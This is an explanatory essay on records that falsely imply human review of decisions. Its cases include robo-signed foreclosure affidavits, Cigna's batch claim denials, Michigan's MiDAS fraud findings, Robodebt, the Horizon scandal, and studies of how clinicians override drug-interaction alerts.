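However, using a deeming clause to attribute a computer's output to the Commissioner would not show that the legal conditions for waiving tax interest had been met. The law required him to be satisfied of certain things, such as that a waiver was fair and reasonable. Deeming also does not make a wrong calculation lawful, as Australia learned from Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. A deeming clause might not have helped Pintarich either, because the office had used the template to write letters, not to make the decision about interest.

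### When a court may ask what an official did

American courts faced a related problem in the 1930s, when market agencies that bought and sold livestock brought fifty suits against an order by the Secretary of Agriculture setting their maximum rates. The agencies alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence and had learned about the case only by consulting his employees. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if an assistant had heard and considered the case and the Secretary had not. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." Assistants could still collect and sift the evidence. The agencies were entitled to prove that the Secretary's own description of his procedure was wrong.

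The Secretary then testified that he had dipped into the bulky record and read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court struck down his order for a different reason: the agencies had not had a fair chance to answer the government's case. It added that judges should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required.

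The Secretary of Agriculture made a new order, and the market agencies' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court said he should never have been questioned about this. Justice Frankfurter compared him to a judge, because losing parties cannot question a judge about how he reached his judgment.

The 1936 and 1941 rulings are consistent in principle, because a court can establish whether the Secretary received the evidence without examining his thinking as he weighed it. But the lawyers had also asked how much of the record he had studied, which falls somewhere between the two, and the Court disapproved of those questions as well.

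American courts also apply a presumption of regularity. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the Supreme Court said that courts presume officials have properly carried out their duties unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. Suppose a federal agency's workflow approves a permit when a timer runs out and logs an official's name. A neighbour who challenges the permit has to overcome the presumption that the official considered it, but she generally cannot question the official. The workflow's settings could also show what happened, but the agency holds them and courts usually review only the record it compiles, so the false entry may stand.

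*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allowed some questioning of officials about their decisions. If the agency made formal findings at the time, a challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. If the agency made no findings, questioning may be the only way to learn its reasons. An agency that attaches standard findings to every automatic approval could therefore be better protected from questioning than one that writes nothing down.

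Limiting such questioning makes sense because otherwise anyone who lost a case could demand to cross-examine the official, who may have decided thousands of cases and remember few of them. The case for limits is weaker for phantom oversight, because a court can check whether a timer expired without questioning the official.

The presumption can also help the person challenging an agency. Pintarich relied on it when the tax office pointed out that Celantano had not satisfied himself of the conditions for a waiver. The Federal Court of Australia did not rule on that argument, because the majority had already found that there was no decision.

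### Lawyers' signatures on mass-produced claims

The presumption is for public officials, so American debt collectors cannot use it. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids them to make false, deceptive or misleading statements, and courts ask how the "least sophisticated consumer" would understand a statement. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), an agency was trying to collect $9.42 from Christ Clomon for magazines. Its computers sent form letters to about a million debtors a year. Five of the six letters Clomon received carried a reproduced signature of Philip Jackson, the agency's part-time general counsel. Jackson had approved the wording and the procedure, but he had never seen her file and did not know who was getting the letters.

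Jackson had given a standing permission, but each letter appeared to be his judgment on one debtor. He argued that the letters were accurate because he was a lawyer and they came from him. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a lawyer's signature implies that he has formed an opinion about how to handle that debtor's case, at least when the letter doesn't indicate otherwise. It upheld damages of $1,000, the statutory maximum, although Clomon had claimed no actual loss.

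That qualification suggests that a disclaimer might be enough, but in *Lesher v. Law Offices of Mitchell N. Kay* (2011) the Third Circuit gave no effect to one printed on the back of a law firm's letter, partly because it contradicted the impression given on the front. An honest label may therefore fail if readers see the name first and the label contradicts what it implies.

Jackson did nothing in Clomon's case, but in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014) a lawyer did review the complaint briefly. Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, sued Bock over a credit card debt of $8,021.57. Software and staff who were not lawyers checked the data and filled in a standard complaint, which went into a queue for Ralph Gulko, the lawyer responsible for approving the firm's New Jersey complaints. He compared details on two screens and typed "GD", for "good", which generated his signature.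 On 20 October 2011 he approved 663 of the 673 complaints he reviewed, and computer records showed that he had Bock's file open for four seconds.

Judge Kevin McNulty held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable inquiry into the claim. He found that Gulko had done neither, but he did not object to the automation. Nobody at the firm had read the card agreement or the document transferring the debt to Pressler's client, although the complaint began by alleging that the client owned the account. McNulty said he might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned about those documents in some other way.

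Gulko's ten rejections show that he could stop a complaint, whereas Uber did not prove that its reviewers could. But Gulko was checking for mismatched data and warning flags, so the rejections don't show that he assessed whether a claim was sound.

Pressler appealed. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015) reports that two federal consumer agencies backed Bock, arguing that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard". The appeal court did not rule on that argument. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP* (2016), it sent the case back for McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered a concrete injury, a requirement for federal plaintiffs that the Supreme Court had recently stressed. Pressler said Bock had not, because he did not deny owing the money and had settled the debt case for $3,000.

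McNulty again found for Bock in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2017), and said he would re-enter the judgment, which carried $1,000 in damages. He said a debtor is not entitled to a lawyer's review, but is entitled to "truthful information about whether such review has occurred". On this reasoning, a false impression of review injures the debtor even if the debt is real and the amount is right.

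McNulty based that right on a debt-collection statute, and it would not obviously extend to a manager's name on a refund. His view of injury is also harder to defend since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a person cannot sue in federal court over a statutory violation that caused them no concrete harm. A debtor who owed the full amount and lost nothing by the deception might now be unable to sue there, even if computer records showed that no lawyer had opened her file.

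## Inquiries and lawsuits over decisions issued in bulk

The law firm's computers had recorded how long a lawyer had Bock's file open, so Bock could show that it was only four seconds. People who receive a decision issued in somebody's name rarely have such evidence. Even so, lawsuits, official inquiries and reporters have exposed several much larger operations. In some, employees signed thousands of documents they had not read, and in others no person had acted.

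### Signed but not read

In much of the United States, a mortgage lender has to go to court to take a borrower's house. Around 2010, judges routinely decided these cases from paperwork, relying on an affidavit in which an employee of the mortgage servicer (the company that collects the payments) swore to what the borrower owed.

Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In August 2009 he signed one for a case against Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine. He swore in it that he had custody of the loan records and that true copies of the loan documents were attached. A notary certified that Stephan had appeared in person to swear to this.

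Bradbury's lawyer, Thomas Cox, questioned Stephan under oath the following June. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (Maine District Court, 2010), Stephan estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. That would leave 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, if he did nothing else. He checked the principal, interest, late charges and escrow (money set aside for taxes and insurance) against the company's computer system. He also looked at the borrower's name and whether he himself had authority to sign for the lender. He did not read the rest or check the attachments, and his staff took the signed papers to the notary without him.

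Stephan told Cox that he checked the numbers on every affidavit, but later accounts tend to leave this out. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), an audit for the federal housing department, describes him as signing without verifying the information. Stephan had reason to present himself well, and the auditors also relied on his earlier testimony in Florida. But if he was telling the truth, an entry reading "J. Stephan compared four balances with the servicing system" would have been accurate. The affidavit was false because he also swore to many things he had not looked at.

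GMAC argued that the defects in the affidavit were procedural, but some of them mattered. Justice Levy, dissenting in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011), answered that the affidavit left out an agreement that had changed the terms of Bradbury's loan. The affidavit also gave a date for the transfer of her mortgage that, if correct, would have made the agreement ineffective, because GMAC would have signed it after giving up the mortgage.

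The trial judge found that Fannie Mae, the mortgage company suing Bradbury, had submitted the affidavit in bad faith. He dismissed the case, though Fannie Mae could file it again, and ordered the company to pay Bradbury's costs of proving the bad faith. He declined to hold GMAC in contempt, and Maine's highest court upheld his decision, according to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*. Levy wanted a hearing on contempt, partly because a Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC for the same practices in 2006. GMAC's employees continued those practices after the Florida sanction, which came four years before "robo-signing" became a national scandal.

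GMAC suspended foreclosures in 23 states and apologised. In its statement, reproduced in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010), it also stressed that foreclosure begins only after many months of missed payments. Pressler had similarly pointed out that Bock owed the money. Most of GMAC's borrowers may well have been behind on their payments, but judges relied on the affidavit to find out whether a particular borrower was.

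The HUD Office of Inspector General found similar practices at the five largest servicers of federally insured mortgages. Most signers at Wells Fargo checked only that their names were typed correctly. The company had given some of them the title "vice president of loan documentation", though their only duty was signing. A notary at Bank of America said his target was 75 to 80 documents an hour. One of his colleagues notarised her own signature. In ProPublica's *Read the depositions that sparked the foreclosure scandal*, a Chase employee says she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, only "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

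The auditors had less evidence about how often the amounts were wrong. Chase could document the debt for only four of the 36 affidavits they examined, and three of those four were inaccurate. That sample is too small to estimate the error rate across the industry, and the auditors complained that companies had restricted interviews and withheld records. In February 2012 the five servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. It required signers to have personally reviewed the evidence and barred the companies from paying employees by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

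Stephan handled each document, but doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, could reject claims in batches. In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". Cheryl Dopke, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, signed the denial letter.

Van Terheyden suspected that she had not taken much care. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how PxDx, the system behind the letter, worked. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Internal documents showed that the company's doctors denied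 more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Dopke alone had rejected 121,000 claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that average.

These bulk signatures fail the minimal definition of a decision because the doctor did not have the patient's case before her. The letter correctly named her and she had clicked to sign, but a reader would take the letter to mean that a doctor had considered whether this patient needed this test. Many states require company doctors to do that before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

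Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defended it as a cheap way to find claims the company was entitled to refuse. Reviewing a small claim could cost more than paying it. This is a reasonable argument for having a rule, but not for presenting its output as a doctor's opinion. A letter explaining that the diagnosis code was not on Cigna's list for this test would have been honest and shown van Terheyden what to dispute.

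Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients did not lose care, since the reviews took place after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain. Muney contradicted this denial, saying on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. The evidence for batch signing is strong because the reporters had documents as well as anonymous interviews, but they could not establish what share of claims the system approved.

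A second Cigna doctor reviewed van Terheyden's appeal and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. The test was meant to find out whether he had a deficiency, and it showed that he did. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

Few patients appealed PxDx denials, and Cigna itself expected only 5% to do so. In a follow-up article, ProPublica reported that the head of a congressional committee had written to the company about PxDx. She cited denials in which an insurer refuses to approve a procedure in advance, about 80% of which are overturned. She wrote that those figures suggested PxDx was making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover. The comparison is loose, because PxDx mostly dealt with inexpensive tests and treatments that patients had already had.

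Two Cigna members sued in California in 2023, alleging that the company broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. According to The Hospitalist, their complaint also relies on the 1.2-second average, and Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify codes.

### Findings that nobody made

Michigan's unemployment agency issued fraud decisions that no human signed. In October 2013 it introduced a computer system called MiDAS, which searched claimants' records for discrepancies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system flagged a claimant, generated a questionnaire, and then used logic trees to determine whether the claimant had committed fraud. The system could then collect the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

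Claimants had ten days to answer the questionnaire. One question, according to an opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* published by vLex, was whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits. Answering yes led to a finding of fraud. The agency did not tell claimants why it suspected them. Failing to return the questionnaire also led to a finding of fraud, according to a 2023 appeals court opinion published by FindLaw.

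The agency could therefore find that a claimant had lied on purpose because she hadn't replied, without any official having looked at her case. Silence was weak evidence of lying, because some people never saw the agency's messages. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court describes how the agency wrote to Teddy Broe through an online account he had stopped opening because he was no longer receiving benefits. The agency charged him more than $8,000 and took his tax refunds.

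Grant Bauserman did see his notices and protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. In December 2014 it had told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested through the agency's website, and the agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearings office, which sent it back. The agency took the refund the following June. In September 2015, after finally reading what he had submitted, it declared its findings "null and void" and repaid him.

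The agency had stopped issuing automatic fraud findings that August. The scale of the errors became public in December 2016, after Congressman Sander Levin asked for a review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The agency re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). This gives the usually quoted error rate of 93%.

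The reversal rate was lower once the review was finished. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and nobody had appealed. If the first batch was part of this group, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. Most of the people it cleared had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so the figures measure only how often the accusation of fraud was wrong.

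The review also covered 22,589 cases that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of them. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, and the totals do not show what each investigator did, so the gap between 85% and 44% is not a reliable measure of the benefit of involving a person.

They do show that many wrong accusations remained even when a person was involved. Bad data was part of the reason. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier update, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72% of the reversals in this group to the agency's practice of averaging quarterly wages. If a claimant earned all her wages in March, averaging makes it look as though she also worked in January and February, when she was claiming benefits. An investigator who relied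 on those figures could review the case carefully and still reach the wrong result.

State law set penalties at up to four times the sum in question, and the fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The agency replaced its director, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that Bauserman and Broe could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The ruling let their claim go ahead but did not decide whether they had proved it. The state later settled.

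Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used averaging in much the same way. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year, and compared the result with the income she had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have hidden her wages. In the automated version, the agency asked her to confirm or correct the figures. If she did not respond, the system calculated a debt from the average, and she received a demand that presented her assumed income as fact.

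The government abandoned this use of averaging in November 2019 after legal challenges and agreed the next year to refund the debts. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes concluded in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law.

By then another Australian system was cancelling payments unlawfully. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers could lose their income support if they repeatedly missed interviews or failed to apply for jobs. Officials originally had to impose these penalties. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* explains that a 2022 change in the law instead required a human decision-maker to consider the person's circumstances first. The computers kept cancelling payments automatically, and 964 people lost theirs between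 April 2022 and July 2024.

In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that these cancellations were not lawful and that the effect on jobseekers was probably "profound, if not catastrophic". The responsible department accepted all the recommendations, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025).

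The same Act treats a computer's decision as the Secretary's, but that fiction could not supply the consideration that the new law required.

The case also shows that a record can become misleading without anyone changing the software. Until April 2022, a stored status of "cancelled" implied only that the jobseeker had met the conditions for losing the payment, but after that it also implied that someone had considered her circumstances. An organisation that tests its approval workflow only at installation would miss such a change.

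### The wrong person's name

In other cases a person did act, but the record named someone else. DocX, a company in Georgia, prepared mortgage documents for servicers, which had authorised only certain employees to sign. Lorraine Brown, who ran DocX, had other employees forge the authorised employees' signatures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*, the company produced more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents in six years. It also used cheaper temporary workers, some of whom signed thousands of documents a day. Brown pleaded guilty and went to prison.

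County officials in Michigan had become suspicious of the paperwork. Legal Newsline's *Mich. AG announces sentencing in DocX president case* reports that the name Linda Green appeared on thousands of documents in many different handwritings. A log would not reveal such differences, because the username "j.meyer" looks the same whoever is using the account.

In Baltimore, about 2,000 red-light camera tickets may have carried a dead police officer's signature. Each ticket included a sworn statement that an officer had reviewed the images and confirmed the violation. Officer James Fowler died in a car accident on 27 September 2010, but his signature appeared on a ticket for a violation on 12 January 2011. According to WBAL-TV's *Dead Baltimore Officer 'Signed' Citations* (2011), the driver knew a retired officer, who recognised Fowler's name.

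The police blamed a computer error by the company that ran the cameras. They said another officer had reviewed each violation and that their internal copies showed the right name. If so, the reviews took place and only the drivers' copies were false. The television station did not report seeing the internal copies, which could have confirmed this.

Even a correct name would not have shown that the review was careful. In a story about a speeding ticket for a stationary minivan, WKAR (2012), citing the Baltimore Sun, reported that the police department said one officer could review up to 1,200 camera tickets in a day. That allows 24 seconds per ticket in an eight-hour shift.

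The British Post Office's Horizon scandal involved accounting records rather than approvals, but it raised the same question of whether a name in a log proves who acted. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall they were responsible for. The Post Office relied on records from its Horizon computer system to demand money from them and prosecute many for theft or false accounting.

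More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In the High Court of Justice's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in the Horizon accounting system could cause false shortfalls. He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could insert or change data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as though someone at the branch had entered it. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could alter branch records remotely.

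This finding made the identity attached to a Horizon transaction much weaker evidence of who made it, although it does not show that Fujitsu's staff caused any particular shortfall. A subpostmaster had little chance of proving that they had caused one, because English criminal courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters before Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

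### Which part of each record was false

Meyer's log entry contains claims about who acted, what she did and when. Many official decisions also contain a stated or implied claim about their basis, such as that someone examined the evidence. The table shows which of these claims were false or misleading in each case.

| Case | Actor | Act | Time | Basis | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAC affidavits | Correct | False: Stephan did not swear before the notary | Notary certified an appearance that never took place | False: he lacked the knowledge he swore to | Signed unread, one document at a time |
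| Cigna denials | Correct | Misleading: a batch click looked like a review of one claim | Not disputed | Misleading: a mismatch of codes looked like a medical opinion | Bulk signature |
| MiDAS, computer-only findings | The agency, though no official acted | Misleading: nobody had considered the case | Not disputed | Often false: silence or averaged wages counted as fraud | Default; nobody acted |
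| Robodebt, automated debts | The agency, though no official acted | Misleading: nobody had checked the debt | Not disputed | False: average income counted as actual income | Default; nobody acted |
| Jobseekers' payments | The department, though no official acted | False: nobody considered the person's circumstances | Not disputed | Missing: the law required that consideration | Default left in place after the law changed; nobody acted |
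| DocX documents | False | False: the named person had not signed | Not established | Not established | Another actor |
| Baltimore tickets | False | Correct, according to the police | Not disputed | Correct, according to the police | Software printed the wrong name |
| Horizon transactions | Could be false | Could be false | Not established | Could be false | Another actor's access, as well as bugs |

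The time was rarely the problem, probably because software usually records it automatically. An accurate time can also expose a false name, as the date on Fowler's ticket did.

Naming the right person would have made the Baltimore and DocX records more accurate. In Stephan's and Dopke's cases the name was already right, but a correct record would have described a smaller act, such as checking four balances or submitting a batch. The records for MiDAS and the two Australian systems needed to show that no person had made the decision.

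Like the European rulings, these cases cannot show how common false records are. Nobody counted the accurate records that similar organisations kept, and the false ones often came to light by luck. If the camera company's software had printed the name of a living officer, the driver's friend would have had no reason to notice. The 85% reversal rate in Michigan measures wrong accusations within one system, not how often records name people who took no part in the decision.

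The cases are also skewed towards decisions that hurt someone. Homeowners, patients and benefit claimants had reason to object, and a few had lawyers who could demand documents. A customer who receives €4,800 because a timer ran out is unlikely to ask whether Meyer really approved it.

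## What clinical override logs show about clinicians' decisions

Hospital prescribing software logs the warnings it shows to doctors whether or not the patient comes to harm, so its records provide a broader sample than lawsuits and inquiries do. Researchers have counted how clinicians responded to millions of these warnings. For a few hundred, they have also checked the patient's chart to see whether the reason the clinician gave was true.

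Many of the warnings concern two drugs that interact. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the patient's other medication and shows a warning if it finds a known interaction. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied such a system in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. If a combination was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. If it was less dangerous but still likely to cause serious injury, she could cancel the order or override the warning. To override it, she had to pick a reason from a list: she would monitor the patient as recommended, she would adjust the dose, the patient had already tolerated the combination, or there was no reasonable alternative. She could also choose "other" and type an explanation.

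The software recorded both drugs, the date, the practice, the prescriber and the reason. Some systems also record when the warning window opened and closed, so a researcher can work out how long it was on the screen.

An override normally meets the minimal definition of a decision, so rubber-stamping is a bigger worry here than phantom oversight.

### Override rates and chart reviews

Clinicians override most warnings. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers 3.1 million interaction warnings from ten American sites in 2016. Clinicians overrode 91% of them, ranging from 65% to 95% across sites. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million warnings of all kinds at two hospitals in Riyadh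 over two and a half years. Physicians overrode 95.2%. Four-fifths of these were about duplicate drugs. A doctor who prescribed tablets of different strengths to make up a 9 mg dose of warfarin could set off several at once.

The override rate is lower where the warnings are more selective. It was 60% in the Boston practices, whose hospital group had spent years removing false alarms. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings (37%) about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Emergency doctors overrode 4%, and doctors in family and internal medicine overrode 52%. The emergency doctors may have found the warnings more convincing or just had another painkiller available, and the counts fit either explanation.

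A high override rate can mean that clinicians are careless or that they are rightly ignoring useless warnings, and somebody has to read the charts to find out which. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, judged about 60% of overrides at a large teaching hospital appropriate. The share varied widely by type of warning. It was 98% for duplicate-drug warnings and 2.2% for warnings that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidneys. In Riyadh, two pharmacists judged 244 of 307 overrides appropriate, but only 16 of 37 for one type of allergy warning.

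Slight and colleagues judged that 68% of the 496 overrides they examined were appropriate. They drew these from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the figure does not describe a typical prescriber. Many of the inappropriate overrides were serious, including 45 that put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Chart reviews are expensive, which is probably why they are small. The Riyadh sample covered about one in every 14,000 overrides. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) looked at 22 systematic reviews of research on such warnings. Ten reported override rates, and only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

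Even chart reviewers judge the outcome of a decision rather than the thinking behind it. A doctor at the teaching hospital who dismissed every duplicate-drug warning without reading it would have been right 98% of the time.

### What the stated reasons are worth

The reason field is supposed to fill this gap. Wright and colleagues list several purposes for it. It can show that the doctor knew about the danger, which may matter in a malpractice case, and it can save the pharmacist a phone call. It can also prompt the doctor to reconsider and help the hospital identify which warnings to fix.

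For the overrides that Slight and colleagues had judged appropriate, a pharmacist checked whether the patient's chart supported the reason the clinician had chosen from the list.

| Reason chosen | Overrides checked | What the pharmacist looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | An order for the right test within a set time, such as two weeks for digoxin | 43 (36%) |
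| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | The recommended dose change or, if the warning gave no dose, monitoring and any change it called for | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Enough time on the newer drug (five half-lives) | 63 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | A possible reason somewhere in the notes | 70 (88%) |

Of the reasons clinicians gave for overrides, the least informative had the best support in patients' charts and the most common had the worst. The comparison isn't quite fair, because "a possible reason" is much easier to find in a chart than a test ordered on time. But it shows that clinicians can make a sound decision without explaining it, and can give a respectable explanation that the chart doesn't support.

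The doctor may have meant the promise in "will monitor" and forgotten it, or the patient may have had the test at another clinic. The doctor may also have picked the phrase to close the alert window. The log entry is the same in each case, and a reader has reason to doubt it only because the chart contains no test order.

Clinicians often explain an override by giving something they plan to do. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerned high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 warnings. In 661 of those overrides, the reason they chose was a planned action, such as repeating the measurement or talking to the patient. They chose "will review chart" 188 times, putting off a review that a reader of the log might assume came before the decision.

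At the ten sites Wright and colleagues studied, the largest group of override reasons was "will monitor or take precautions", at about 40% of the total. This group also includes "interaction noted" and "aware of interaction", which don't commit the clinician to any action. One site contributed two-thirds of all the reasons in the study, so the percentages largely reflect that site's habits.

Other reasons could not have explained the override. Seven of the ten sites offered reasons unrelated to drug interactions, often because they used one list for every type of warning. Clinicians chose these reasons almost 85,000 times, for example giving "patient is NOT pregnant" as the reason for overriding an interaction warning. Wright and colleagues suspect that many people pick the first reason on the list, or a random one, to get past the screen. They did not test this because they had only the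 total for each reason, not the order in which each site listed the reasons.

In Riyadh, the most common reason was "physician approved override", which accounted for 43% of overrides and only repeated what the click had already recorded. For another 38%, the entry was "no overridden reason selected". The reason field therefore added nothing in about four out of five cases. Physicians could also type an explanation, and did so 13,461 times, but 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" and "Gjgfh". Wright and colleagues did not collect typed reasons, partly because their earlier work had found private patient details, and sometimes passwords, in them.

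Requiring clinicians to give a reason for an override ensures that one is recorded but doesn't make it more reliable. Two of the ten American sites required a reason and had one for every override. At the other sites, clinicians gave a reason for between 8% and 82% of overrides. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), a junior doctor said that nobody knew how to answer some warnings, "So you just choose something that makes sense." But participants in the same interviews thought required reasons were worthwhile for important warnings, because having to justify an override forced them to at least skim the text.

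### How long the warning was on the screen

If clinicians' stated reasons are unreliable, the time they keep a warning open might be better evidence, since the software measures it without asking them. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) showed that this time could be calculated from ordinary log files. The median across 25,965 interaction warnings was 8 seconds. Clinicians closed the ten most frequent warnings faster than those that appeared only once, as one would expect if they recognised the frequent ones.

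The longest time logged for a drug warning was 4,913 seconds, or about 82 minutes. The doctor probably didn't spend all of it reading, so a long time can mean that the doctor had walked away.

For that reason, *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) left out alerts that stayed open for more than ten minutes. The study covered 1.2 million pop-up warnings and reminders at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, excluding interaction warnings because the system could not time them accurately. Clinicians closed 67% of the hospital alerts and 39% of the outpatient alerts in under three seconds. Patient safety warnings stayed open longer, for a median of about five seconds.

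Three seconds is longer than Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denied claim, but the difference is weak evidence of how carefully people decided. Many of the Duke pop-ups were requests for something simple, such as a missing weight, and a doctor who had seen the same one many times could understand it at a glance. Elias and colleagues accept this possibility, although they think many clinicians were closing the windows out of habit.

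The experiment in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) gives more reason for caution, because the time a warning stayed on screen did not predict whether the response was correct. In it, 127 university students entered prescriptions in a training version of real hospital software. Warnings appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the first 60 orders, depending on the group. Everyone then entered the same 20 orders and saw the same ten warnings. Students who had seen the fewest warnings earlier kept each one open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups, but they did not respond correctly more often.

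The students had little clinical knowledge and no real patients were at risk, so doctors may behave differently. But the students were much more likely to be right when the correct response was to override than when it was to cancel the order, which suggests that overriding had become a habit. Baysari and colleagues think the students had learned that overriding got the task done and had no consequences.

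Newton and colleagues' interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia help explain why equally quick responses to a warning can mean different things. Some doctors described clicking warnings away without taking them in. Others recognised a warning from its title or layout and felt they had dealt with it properly, and a few said that warnings they quickly dismissed were still useful reminders. Slow responses were ambiguous too, because badly written warnings take longer to understand. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times are not enough to measure alert fatigue. Their own evidence consists only of what volunteers said about themselves, with no logs to compare it with.

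A clinician's next action may be more informative than how long she waits. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what physicians did after opening 616 messages that did not interrupt their work. They went straight to the patient's record after 34% of the messages overall, 55% of those recommending a medication and 28% of those that only gave information. Opening the record doesn't prove that the physician thought about the recommendation, but it is a separate action that someone just clearing a list would have no reason to take. Not opening it is weaker evidence that the physician ignored the message, because a message that only gives information may not need any follow-up.

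### Accepting a warning leaves less evidence

Most of this research is about overrides, because the software prompts clinicians to explain those. If the Boston doctor cancelled her order, she did not have to say why. She might have checked the interaction and changed her mind, or just assumed the alert was right.

At Duke, hospital clinicians took a median of 2.2 seconds to respond to a pop-up they could just accept, and 7.1 seconds when they had to type something or choose from a menu. Some of the extra five seconds may have gone into thinking, but finding an option and clicking it also takes time. The effect can also wear off. When Duke introduced a warning about high blood pressure that required an explanation, the median response time fell from ten seconds to six by the third month.

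*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* is one of the few studies that check whether accepting a warning was the right response. Its reviewers read the charts for 200 warnings that physicians had overridden and 182 that they had not, and considered only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant. At least 154 of the warnings that physicians had not overridden were therefore irrelevant. The sample came from drugs whose warnings physicians often overrode, so it probably contained more irrelevant warnings than usual, and following an irrelevant warning may do no harm. Still, the logged responses to those 154 warnings are not evidence that a physician considered the warning and found it correct.

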